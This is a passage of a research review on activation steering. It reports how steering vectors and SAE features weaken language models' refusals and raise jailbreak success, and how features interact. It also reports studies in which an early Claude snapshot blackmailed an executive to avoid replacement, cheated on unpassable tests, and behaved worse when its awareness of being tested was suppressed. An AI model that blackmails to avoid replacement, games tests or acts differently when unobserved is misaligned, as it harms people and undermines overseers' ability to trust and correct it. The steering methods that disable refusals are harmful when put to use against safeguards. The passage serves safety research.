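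The helpfulness vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless instructions from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. Both vectors also made the models less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The helpfulness vector raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B. Under an automated jailbreak attack, Llama-2-7B's rate was 77% without steering, 95% with the helpfulness vector and about 89% with the JSON vector.

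The result for helpfulness isn't very surprising. The vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so it can hardly count as an ordinary feature, even though the instructions used to build it were harmless. JSON is a better test, because a data format has no obvious connection to safety. Its effect was smaller and depended on who was judging. Xiong and colleagues used two different models to count refusals on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests:

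| Model | Judge | No steering | Helpfulness | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RoBERTa | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | RoBERTa | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mistral | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | RoBERTa | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B | Mistral | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons. JSON steering lowered them by only 3–5 points as measured by the Mistral judge, and by 2–15 points as measured by the RoBERTa judge. The two judges also produced different refusal rates for unsteered Llama-3-8B, so the exact size of these effects is hard to trust.

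Xiong and colleagues also tried to make the helpfulness vector safer by rebuilding it from 50 harmless instructions with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 36% with the original vector to 5%, close to the unsteered rate of 4% in that comparison. Under the jailbreak attack, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering.

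The safer vector did little to make the model more helpful, however, because unsteered Llama-3-8B already refused only 2% of harmless instructions. The safer vector lowered this to 1%, and the original lowered it to 0%. The fix also depends on knowing which safeguard to protect. Adding examples of refusal protects refusal, but the vector might still damage a safeguard that the examples don't cover.

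*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns a broader kind of damage, emergent misalignment, caused by steering instead of training. This fits with OpenAI's finding that turning up a toxic-persona feature produced misaligned answers in GPT-4o. Its relevance to ordinary features depends on which vector causes the misalignment. A vector built from insecure code already reflects bad behaviour, so misalignment caused by a writing-style vector would be much stronger evidence that ordinary features can affect a model's whole character.

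### The dispute over the refusal direction

Ordinary vectors may damage safety because they happen to point slightly against the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions to build difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. None of these traits is about refusal, but they are less ordinary than a country or a data format because they come up in discussions of AI safety.

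In one extreme case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its harmful compliance rate from 4% to 42%. Steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 points on plainly worded harmful requests. With simple jailbreak prompts, the changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise.

A vector's label did not reliably indicate its effect. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them safer. The second also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A developer who subtracted it to make a model less prejudiced might therefore weaken the model's refusals. This is a problem for claim (a), because correcting one labelled fault could damage a different safeguard.

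Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. Li and colleagues measured the cosine between each vector and the refusal direction, and compared it with how much steering changed the success of one type of jailbreak. They then projected the refusal direction $r$ out of each vector and steered again to see how much smaller the changes became:

| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect | Reduction in effect after removal |
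|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.15 | 2% |
| Llama 7B | −0.93 | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 17% |
| Qwen 7B | −0.92 | 17% |
| Qwen 14B | −0.95 | 16% |
| Qwen 32B | −0.94 | 20% |

In every model except the smallest, overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation among vectors. But removing the overlapping part reduced the effect by less than a quarter. If that part were the whole cause, removing it should have restored safety almost completely.

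Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not. Refusal may depend on several directions, including $r$. A vector that opposes $r$ may also oppose the others, which would explain how overlap with $r$ can predict the damage so well while causing only part of it. Alternatively, later layers may recreate the component that the researchers removed. Researchers could test this by holding the reading along $r$ at its unsteered value in every later layer. If the model then refused normally, recreation would be the likely cause.

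Korznikov and colleagues concluded that steering disrupts the nonlinear process by which the model forms a refusal. They rejected overlap with the refusal direction as the explanation because the 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with that direction. Their results for random directions seem to support this conclusion. More than a third of random directions broke refusal on at least five requests, even though a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space will almost never point close to the refusal direction.

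This argument is weaker than it looks, because a small overlap can matter when the steering is strong. Steering changes the refusal reading by its strength times the cosine, and about 4.6% of random directions have a cosine with the refusal direction below −0.026. At Llama's strength of 0.75, such a direction lowers the refusal reading by

$$0.75 \times 0.026 \approx 0.02$$

or 2% of the length of a typical activation. Overlap alone could therefore produce a failure rate of 4.6% if harmful requests typically exceeded the threshold for refusal by about that much. Researchers could measure whether they do. Until then, an average cosine of 0.027 is not small enough to rule out overlap.

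The signs of the cosines are better evidence against the overlap explanation. If overlap with the refusal direction explained the damage, the harmful features' cosines with that direction should all have the same sign. Of the first seven features in Korznikov and colleagues' ranking, which broke between 25 and 35 requests each, four had positive cosines and three had negative ones, so simple overlap can't explain all seven.

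Overlap also does not easily explain why failures rarely carry over from one request to another. Suppose each feature lowers refusal by a fixed amount and each request has its own threshold. Then a feature that breaks a hard request should also break every easier one, and one feature should never break request A but not B while another breaks B but not A. Korznikov and colleagues found that features that broke harder categories were only slightly more likely to break easier ones, so such cases must be common. This counts against any explanation in which each feature has a single fixed effect, on refusal or on anything else.

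Some of these cases could be noise. Strong steering makes some answers incoherent, and the judge counts those as safe. A slight change in the first few words can also switch a whole answer between refusal and compliance. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed next-token probabilities most at the start of an answer, where the model produces an opening like "Sorry" or "Sure". After an opening that isn't a refusal, the model tends to continue without refusing.

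There is also evidence that the harmful directions have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues found that, in most of the models they tried, combining directions that each worked on one request produced a single direction that worked on many others. This would be surprising if every failure had a separate cause. The shared part could be one of the other refusal directions, or it could affect how the model recognises harm.

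Xiong and colleagues found some evidence that steering affects a model's recognition of harm. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at every layer. Steering moved the activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30, about 61% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under helpfulness steering and 58% under JSON steering. This could be the same kind of overlap that Li and colleagues studied, but with a direction the model uses to detect harm instead of the refusal direction.

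The map is weak evidence, though, because squeezing thousands of dimensions into two can distort distances. Xiong and colleagues describe it as only an illustration. The two vectors also moved nearly the same share of prompts across the map's boundary, but both judges found that the helpfulness vector removed far more of this model's refusals than the other did. Crossing the boundary therefore can't determine whether the model refuses.

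Both sides may be right about the vectors they studied. Trait vectors sometimes change harmful compliance by tens of points, and they can overlap with the refusal direction enough to explain part of that effect. Random directions and most SAE features overlap with it much less and raise harmful compliance by only a few points on average. Something other than the refusal direction probably causes much of that smaller effect.

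### From steered models to ordinary use

These experiments support claim (c), that steering one feature can disturb others and cause new failures. Developers therefore have good reason to repeat their safety tests on a steered model before releasing it, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. But the experiments don't establish claim (b), because the failures occurred only when someone steered the model.

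The experiments offer a hint that features interact. If steering one feature breaks one request but not another, and steering a second feature does the reverse, the effect of each must depend on what else is active. The request activates those other features naturally, but the researchers force the steered feature on, and it might have no such effect at the strength it reaches in normal use.

The steering is strong. If activations had no preferred directions, an activation's component along a random direction would typically be about 1/64 of the activation's length. A steering vector 0.75 times as long as the activation is 48 times that component. This is a lot for one feature to contribute when many others are active, even though real activations do have preferred directions and SAE features can be naturally strong.

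This strength is not unusual for steering, however. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* steered a Llama model to talk about the Eiffel Tower and found that the best strength was about half the length of a typical activation. At that strength, about 2 in 1,000 of Korznikov and colleagues' SAE features broke Llama's refusal to explain how to make a bomb. At 0.75 times the length of a typical activation, about 10 in 1,000 did. The risk grew quickly with strength, so a developer who steers gently may avoid most of it. A test on one request can't measure how much risk remains at natural strengths, where failures might be too rare to appear.

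*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) raises the more basic problem that steering may produce activations that no prompt can produce. The mapping from prompts to activations is surjective if prompts can produce every possible activation. If a model fails with activations that no prompt can produce, this does not show that a user could cause the same failure with a prompt.

A steered activation is unlikely to exactly match one produced by a prompt, because prompts are made of separate tokens, while steering can change an activation by almost any amount in any direction. But if some prompt produces a state close to the steered one, the model will probably behave similarly, and the failure could occur without steering. The distance between the steered state and the nearest state a prompt can produce therefore matters more than whether a prompt can reproduce the steered state exactly.

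States that text can't produce still matter for claim (a). Safety training only covers activations that come from text, so it doesn't train the model to refuse in these states. That may be why steering in even random directions sometimes stops the model from refusing. Steering a safety-relevant feature can also move the model into unfamiliar states, so a developer can't assume safeguards that worked before steering will still work.

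It is uncertain how large the problem is in current commercial models. Korznikov and colleagues tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used smaller ones, all released in 2023 or 2024. The larger Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested tended to be more sensitive to overlap with refusal, but four models from one family are not enough to establish a trend, and newer safety training may have changed this pattern.

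JSON steering comes closest to normal use because Xiong and colleagues set the model's activation along the JSON direction to its average value on prompts that ask for JSON. A user could produce a similar activation just by asking for JSON. To look for a natural interaction, researchers could add that instruction to harmful requests and see whether the unsteered model refuses less often. If it did, they would need to check whether its features for harm and refusal had stayed inactive, and whether turning down the JSON feature restored the refusals.

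## Experiments that measure interaction directly

Adding a JSON instruction to harmful requests would test one suspected interaction. To find out how strongly features interact in general, researchers have to change several features separately and together, then compare the results. A few teams have done this since 2025, mostly on behaviours unrelated to harm.

### What separate effects leave unexplained

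Ma and colleagues measured how well the separate effects of features predict their joint effect. They did the following for each prompt:

1. Take the activation at one layer and token position, and pick the 16 SAE features that are most active there.
2. Draw 384 random subsets of these features, keeping each feature with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, subtract the contributions of the features left out. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including the SAE's reconstruction error.
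4. Run the remaining layers and record a number $g$, such as how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one.
5. Use 256 of the subsets to estimate a separate effect for each feature, and test the estimates on the other 128.
6. Repeat the fit with an extra term for each of the 120 pairs.

The full fit has the form

$$g \approx \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

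where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. The fit with separate effects omits the last sum. SAR₁ is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best such fit leaves unexplained, and SAR₂ is the share that remains after adding pairs. If the features simply add up, SAR₁ is zero.

Suppose there are only two features, and $g$ is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The four subsets are equally likely, so the mean of $g$ is 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. The best fit with separate effects starts at −1/4 and adds 1/2 for each feature:

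| Features present | $g$ | Best fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| First only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Second only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Every squared error is 1/16, so SAR₁ is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3. Measured from the state with neither feature, the interaction is the entire effect, yet separate effects still explain two thirds of the variance because $g$ is higher on average when either feature is present. A pure "both or nothing" rule therefore gives a SAR₁ of only 0.33, and much smaller values can still matter.

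### Features that are already active

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, none of them harmful, in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to copy a name, make a verb agree with its subject, choose a gendered pronoun, recall a fact, work out which of two people received something, and compare numbers.

Separate effects predicted the results very well. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. When Ma and colleagues used this fit to rank the unseen subsets by $g$, the average correlation with the true ranking was 0.978. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse rankings, so the gain did not come just from having more terms.

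SAE features also did better than other ways of dividing up the same activation. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total. The SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated ones, though for comparing numbers they were almost equal. If the later layers processed SAE features no differently from the rotated ones, the two should have scored about the same throughout. The result supports studying features one at a time, because the model seems to process them somewhat separately.

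These low figures come from fairly late layers, where little of the network remains to combine the features. At layer 8 or 9, SAR₁ ranged from 0.11 to 0.32 for the behaviours tested there. It was lower at the later layer in eight of nine comparisons. Rotated contributions showed a similar decline, so part of the decline must come from the shorter remaining computation. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering can work best in earlier layers. Interactions there may be several times larger than the main results suggest.

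The experiment is closer to normal operation than most steering because it never raises a feature above its natural strength. It still creates unusual activations, since a typical subset lacks half of the most active features. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine cases, so the effects of smaller changes were usually closer to additive.

### How a small average can hide a rare failure

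A low SAR₁ does not rule out a dangerous interaction. Suppose each of 16 features adds 1 to a harm score, and the score jumps by a further 4 when five particular features are all present:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{16} s_i + 4\,s_1s_2s_3s_4s_5$$

The five features coincide in 1 subset in 32. The best fit with separate effects partly accounts for the jump by raising its estimate for each of the five from 1 to 1.25. That leaves an unexplained variance of 26/64, out of a total variance of 327/64, so

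$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{26}{327} \approx 0.08$$

This is about the same as the median Ma and colleagues found for pronouns in Llama. But when all five features are present, the fit underestimates the score by 3.25, which is most of the jump. Adding pairwise terms lowers the unexplained share to about 0.05 but still leaves an error of 2.

A random sample can miss rarer combinations. Among 384 subsets, about 12 would contain all five features, but if the jump needed ten particular features, there would be a 69% chance that no subset contained all of them. Taking the median over prompts also hides rare failures, since a large interaction on 1 prompt in 1,000 would leave the median almost unchanged.

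SAR₁ can also understate interaction because it compares subsets of 16 features within one prompt, with everything else in the activation held fixed. Suppose a writing-style feature weakens refusal only when a chemistry feature is active, and the chemistry feature is not among the 16. The style feature will seem to have a separate effect on chemistry prompts and no effect on others, so SAR₁ could be zero on every prompt even though the two features interact strongly.

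### Adding sixteen directions

Ma and colleagues also applied their method to steering. They used 16 features from *CorrSteer* (2025), the method that Ding and colleagues compared with REINS. CorrSteer selected these features because their activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each feature came from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30. The researchers tested 1,024 combinations of the features, adding the directions in each combination at their published strengths and measuring accuracy on 1,400 questions. They fitted the effects on half of the combinations and used them to predict accuracy for the other half.

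| Test | Measure | Separate effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | Rank correlation | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Added directions | Rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Added directions | Unexplained share | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The separate effects of the 16 directions left almost two thirds of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise effects still left more than a third unexplained. A developer who tested each direction individually would therefore have only a rough idea of which combination works best.

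The two tests differ in too many ways to show that features combine neatly in normal operation but badly under steering. They use different behaviours, and one removes features at a single layer while the other adds them at 16 layers. They also score results differently. The active-feature tests mostly used the gap between the scores for two possible next words, which changes smoothly. The steering test used accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, and thresholds like this tend to create interactions. A fairer comparison would remove and add the same features on the same prompts and score both the same way.

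The steering results also varied widely by subject. The fit with only separate effects left 22% of the variance unexplained for engineering questions and 92% for chemistry. In five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics, adding pairs made predictions of unseen combinations worse. Some of these differences may be noise, because each subject had only 100 questions and the fit with pairs has 137 parameters.

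In a smaller version of the steering test, the unexplained share also rose with the number of directions, from 0.26 with six to 0.79 with 20. For active features in a small Gemma model, increasing the number from six to 20 raised SAR₁ for copying only from 0.021 to 0.032. If the steering result holds elsewhere, testing each feature alone will become less informative as developers add safety features to cover more kinds of harm.

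### Combining steering vectors

Other teams have combined difference-in-means vectors instead of SAE features. They usually test whether each vector still has its intended effect when combined with others, which is less exact than measuring interaction but closer to what a developer needs to know.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined vectors for changing the output language, suppressing refusal and shortening the answer. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at a layer where it worked well alone. They scored the answers on every intended change and on whether they remained relevant.

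Combining a language vector with a refusal-suppression vector worked better on average than prompting for the same behaviors in all four models. Combining the language vector with a conciseness vector generally worked worse than prompting. Using all three vectors together also beat prompting, but the results varied more between languages. The safety concern is that a vector that weakens refusal kept working alongside an unrelated one. This doesn't show that a vector that strengthens refusal would be equally robust.

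Beating a prompt is also easy for refusal, because models often refuse even when a user tells them not to. And it does not show that the vectors' effects are additive, which would require comparing their combined effect with the effect of each alone.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. The language and refusal vectors were nearly at right angles, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly. This explanation is plausible but not well established, because the overlap appeared mainly in late layers, whereas they added the language vector in an early layer and the conciseness vector in a middle one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also showed that features can interact strongly even when they are at right angles.

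Earlier attempts to steer several behaviours at once had mixed results. Kang and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which summing several vectors for safety-related concepts into one mostly failed because the behaviours interfered with one another. *SYNC* (2026), which proposes a way to choose layers when combining personas, describes cases in which some behaviours vanished or the model's output collapsed.

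*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two vectors at once weakened trait expression by at least 15% with every method tested. Many answers were somewhat incoherent, and often one trait dominated the other. Applying the vectors at different layers seemed to make the incoherence worse, although Kang and colleagues had success with separate layers. The two teams steered towards different traits at different strengths, so it is hard to say whether a developer should use separate layers.

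Some of these failures may occur because the steering is too strong. Four vectors of length 100 at right angles to one another add up to a vector of length 200, which will weaken other features through normalisation. *SYNC* describes a method that averages the vectors instead, which here gives a length of 50. But each vector then has only a quarter of its original strength, so a behaviour may disappear because its vector is too weak, even if the vectors don't interact.

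### Predicting side effects in advance

Testing every combination is impractical, so several teams have tried to predict from a feature's properties how it will behave when steered. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* did this for 300 features in each of four models. It measured two aspects of each feature's effect. One was how many later features moved noticeably, relative to the size of the change in the output. The other was stability, which is how consistently steering changed the output scores from one text to another. Stability is the average of

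$$|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the scores for all possible next tokens on text $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change over all texts.

Stability gives information about interaction that SAR₁ does not. If a steered feature just added its effect to whatever else was active, $\Delta_i$ would be the same on every text and stability would be 1. The further stability falls below 1, the more the feature's effect depends on its context.

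The paper trained a simple model to predict which features would steer cleanly, meaning with high stability and few side effects. The predictions used the geometry of the SAE's directions, how often features were active, which ones were active together, and how directly each direction affected the next token. Held-out features then gave these results on new texts:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Side effects, predicted clean | Side effects, predicted messy |
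|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter fewer side effects, but they were not reliably more stable. In GPT-2, they were better on both measures, though the evidence for fewer side effects was weaker. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the method for each new model. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

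The low stability in the two larger models may matter more than the predictions. A score near 0.2 means that the same steering, though mild, changes the output very differently on different texts. Depth probably explains part of the contrast with the smaller models, since Pythia had only one layer after the steered one, while Gemma and Llama had about half their layers left. This agrees with the higher SAR₁ that Ma and colleagues found in early layers. But the measure covers every possible next token, so a feature could affect most of them inconsistently and still reliably raise the probability of a refusal.

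In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied refusal. For each feature, they found the lowest steering strength in a fixed list that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts about safety topics. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature was, measured by its average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary.

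More crowded features tended to need weaker steering. The correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama. A likely reason is that steering a feature also steers its neighbours, which helps if they promote refusal too. However, the refusal classifier detected only 57.5% of refusals, so the required strengths are probably overestimates.

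The same crowding may also cause side effects. In GPT-2, it was the best single predictor of how many later features steering would disturb, with a correlation of 0.47. The features that are easiest to steer could therefore have the widest side effects. Nobody has confirmed this by measuring both ease of steering and side effects on the same features, and Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work.

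*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole sets of directions. It builds a table of how much steering along each direction affects every other, then tests how well the angles between directions predict the entries. A developer could use such a table to discover that a politeness vector weakens refusal. The table would miss effects that appear only when the developer steers two directions together, because each entry comes from steering one direction alone.

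### Building products into the dictionary

Instead of measuring interactions between existing features, Koromilas and colleagues built them into the dictionary itself. PolySAE computes the strengths $z_i$ in the same way as an ordinary SAE, but reconstructs the activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

where $a_i$, $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ are directions for single features, pairs and triples, and training sets the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. With both weights at zero, it becomes an ordinary SAE.

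PolySAE adds the features into a small number of weighted totals, then squares and cubes the totals. Squaring $z_1 + z_2$ gives $z_1^2 + 2z_1z_2 + z_2^2$, which contains the product of the two features. A few shared directions can therefore cover all of the roughly 128 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,000 features, without PolySAE learning a separate direction for each pair. The extra terms added only about 3% to the size of the SAE for GPT-2 small.

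Classifiers that used PolySAE's features scored about 8% higher on average than those using ordinary SAE features. This suggests that including product terms leads the SAE to learn cleaner single features. Koromilas and colleagues also steered with the learned interaction directions, which moved the model's output towards the combined meaning. At least some of the product terms' directions therefore affect what the model writes, in addition to helping reconstruct activations.

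A similar dictionary might help with harmful combinations. If two ordinary features together produced a dangerous answer, their product could have its own direction, and a developer could intervene only when both were active, leaving each feature's ordinary uses intact. But Koromilas and colleagues studied how models combine parts of words, phrases and context, and there is no particular reason to expect a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations to include a direction for a rare dangerous pair.

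### Removing several parts together

In experiments that remove parts of a model, whether joint removal does more or less damage than expected gives a clue to how the parts are connected. Suppose an output of 1 needs both of two features in one case, and either of them in another:

| The output needs | Loss without first | Loss without second | Sum of losses | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
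| Both features | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing two features together does less damage than the total damage from removing each one separately if the model needs both, and more if either one is enough.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a clear example of backup in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The paper removed eleven attention heads, including the heads known to copy the name and their backups. Removing each head alone reduced the model's preference for the right name by amounts that added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduced it by 1.30. For a random group of the same size, the sum roughly matched the combined effect. Large interactions can therefore be concentrated in a few parts of the network that do the same job, while most groups show almost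 none.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model trained on cell biology instead of language. When three features were removed together, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper takes this as evidence of redundancy and concludes that the model has no circuits that need several features at once. The table above suggests a different reading, because such circuits would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum. The result therefore can't rule them out.

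The search by Prakash and colleagues for the features behind refusal comes closest to measuring interaction directly with a safety outcome. They trained a statistical model that includes products of features to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then used it to choose further features to remove from Llama. Removing these features stopped far more refusals than removing those chosen by a model with only separate effects.

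Prakash and colleagues conclude that the features behind refusal interact in a fundamentally nonlinear way, but this comparison supports that only weakly. The model with products learned which features appear together in harmful prompts, not how they jointly affect refusal. The two methods also ranked features differently, one by similarity to features already known to matter and the other by size of weight, so the better results could come from a better starting point. The dormant backup features described earlier are stronger evidence, because they show directly that one feature's role depends on another.

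Some of the features that mattered for refusal had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about punctuation or programming. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never broke a refusal, so the effect depended on which features were removed. A developer who protected only the features labelled as harm or refusal would miss most of the features that mattered.

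However, the labels may be misleading. In Llama, most of the dormant features became active on the marker that opens every text. This marker has no meaning of its own, so a label such as "punctuation" may be a poor description of what the feature does there. When people judged which kinds of harm a sample of features related to, they agreed with the activity-based categories only 13% of the time. Some of these features may therefore not be ordinary despite their labels, in which case better labels would help more than a search for interactions.

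## What developers report from their own models

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, because researchers can't steer a model without access to its activations. The developers of the largest models have that access. Anthropic publishes some of its findings in system cards, which it releases with new models to describe their abilities and risks. Its experiments cover serious failures, including blackmail, cheating and the destruction of users' work.

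### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes scenarios in which researchers tempted the model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete evidence against itself. The model often wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

The researchers compared the SAE features of an early training snapshot with those of the final model. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most active on these scenarios. They then collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one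 introducing a real scenario. They steered against one direction at a time, at every token.

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some produced misaligned actions. Most gave rates of 1–5% or zero. The highest rate was 8–9%, but it was picked from 14 results on only 100 prompts, so the true rate for that direction could easily be half as large. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

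As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. If they tested each feature on all 100 prompts, they got 1,000 responses without a failure, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues found that steering Llama with SAE features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. The experiments used different models, tests and strengths, so it is hard to say why their results differ. But strong steering evidently doesn't always damage a model's behaviour, and in the first experiment the choice of feature mattered.

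Steering against the "fake or suspicious content" feature in longer simulated conversations made the model more willing to act unethically. In one conversation, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while noting that this broke the rules. None of the ten SAE labels mentions harm, refusal or deception, so a team that picked safety-relevant features by their labels could easily leave this one out.

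This supports claim (c), that steering one feature can cause new failures, but it is weaker evidence about normal operation. To study normal operation, Anthropic sampled ten unsteered responses from an early snapshot for each of the 100 temptation prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four test-awareness features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The researchers looked at each feature separately and at the sum of all four. Neither analysis would reveal an effect that depends on a particular pair, so interactions could account for some of the unexplained variation, as could many other factors.

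The steering results also have more than one possible explanation. Suspecting a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so its good behavior need not be an attempt to deceive. The steering directions might also contain some representation of ethics, or steering might have made the model reason less carefully. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the written reasoning that usually comes first.

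Later models gave similar results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and had limited effects otherwise. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. Alternatively, it said, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and the model may do the same with real requests. Mowshowitz says this should not be hard to test.

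Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, with three directions representing awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were directions built from sentence pairs unrelated to these topics, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The steering vectors were about a tenth as long as a typical activation, roughly the longest they could be before the model's outputs became strange. Suppressing test awareness mainly made the model more cooperative with misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

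### Desperation and blackmail

Judged by their labels, emotions such as desperation and calm are ordinary features. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic tested whether they affect serious misbehaviour. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters felt each of 171 listed emotions, then recorded its activations as it read the stories back. This gave them a direction for each emotion.

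The directions respond to more than emotional words. In prompts where a user mentioned taking a painkiller and asked for advice, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number changed.

The researchers then used a scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

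Steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "nervous" also raised the rate, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. Moderate steering towards "angry" led to more blackmail, but stronger steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

Desperation had a similar effect on cheating. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" direction became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a cheat, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering towards desperation increased cheating, while steering towards calm reduced it.

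Making the model less calm increased cheating about as much as making it more desperate. The less calm model wrote outbursts in capital letters, but the more desperate model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone who monitored only the text would have missed the change.

This is stronger evidence about ordinary features than most steering experiments in open models provide, because the "desperate" direction was already active in unsteered runs when the model chose blackmail. Steering showed that the direction can influence that choice. But each result involves steering one direction at a time. If desperation is a major cause of blackmail, developers may only need to add it to the features they steer.

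### Interaction or context

The effect of desperation must depend on the situation, since a model can't blackmail anyone without damaging information. Other features presumably represent that information, so some interaction is almost inevitable. But the same is true of nearly any feature, and it doesn't identify which features interact or how strongly.

The experiments Anthropic describes changed one emotion at a time, so the results don't show whether two emotions, such as desperation and nervousness, interact.

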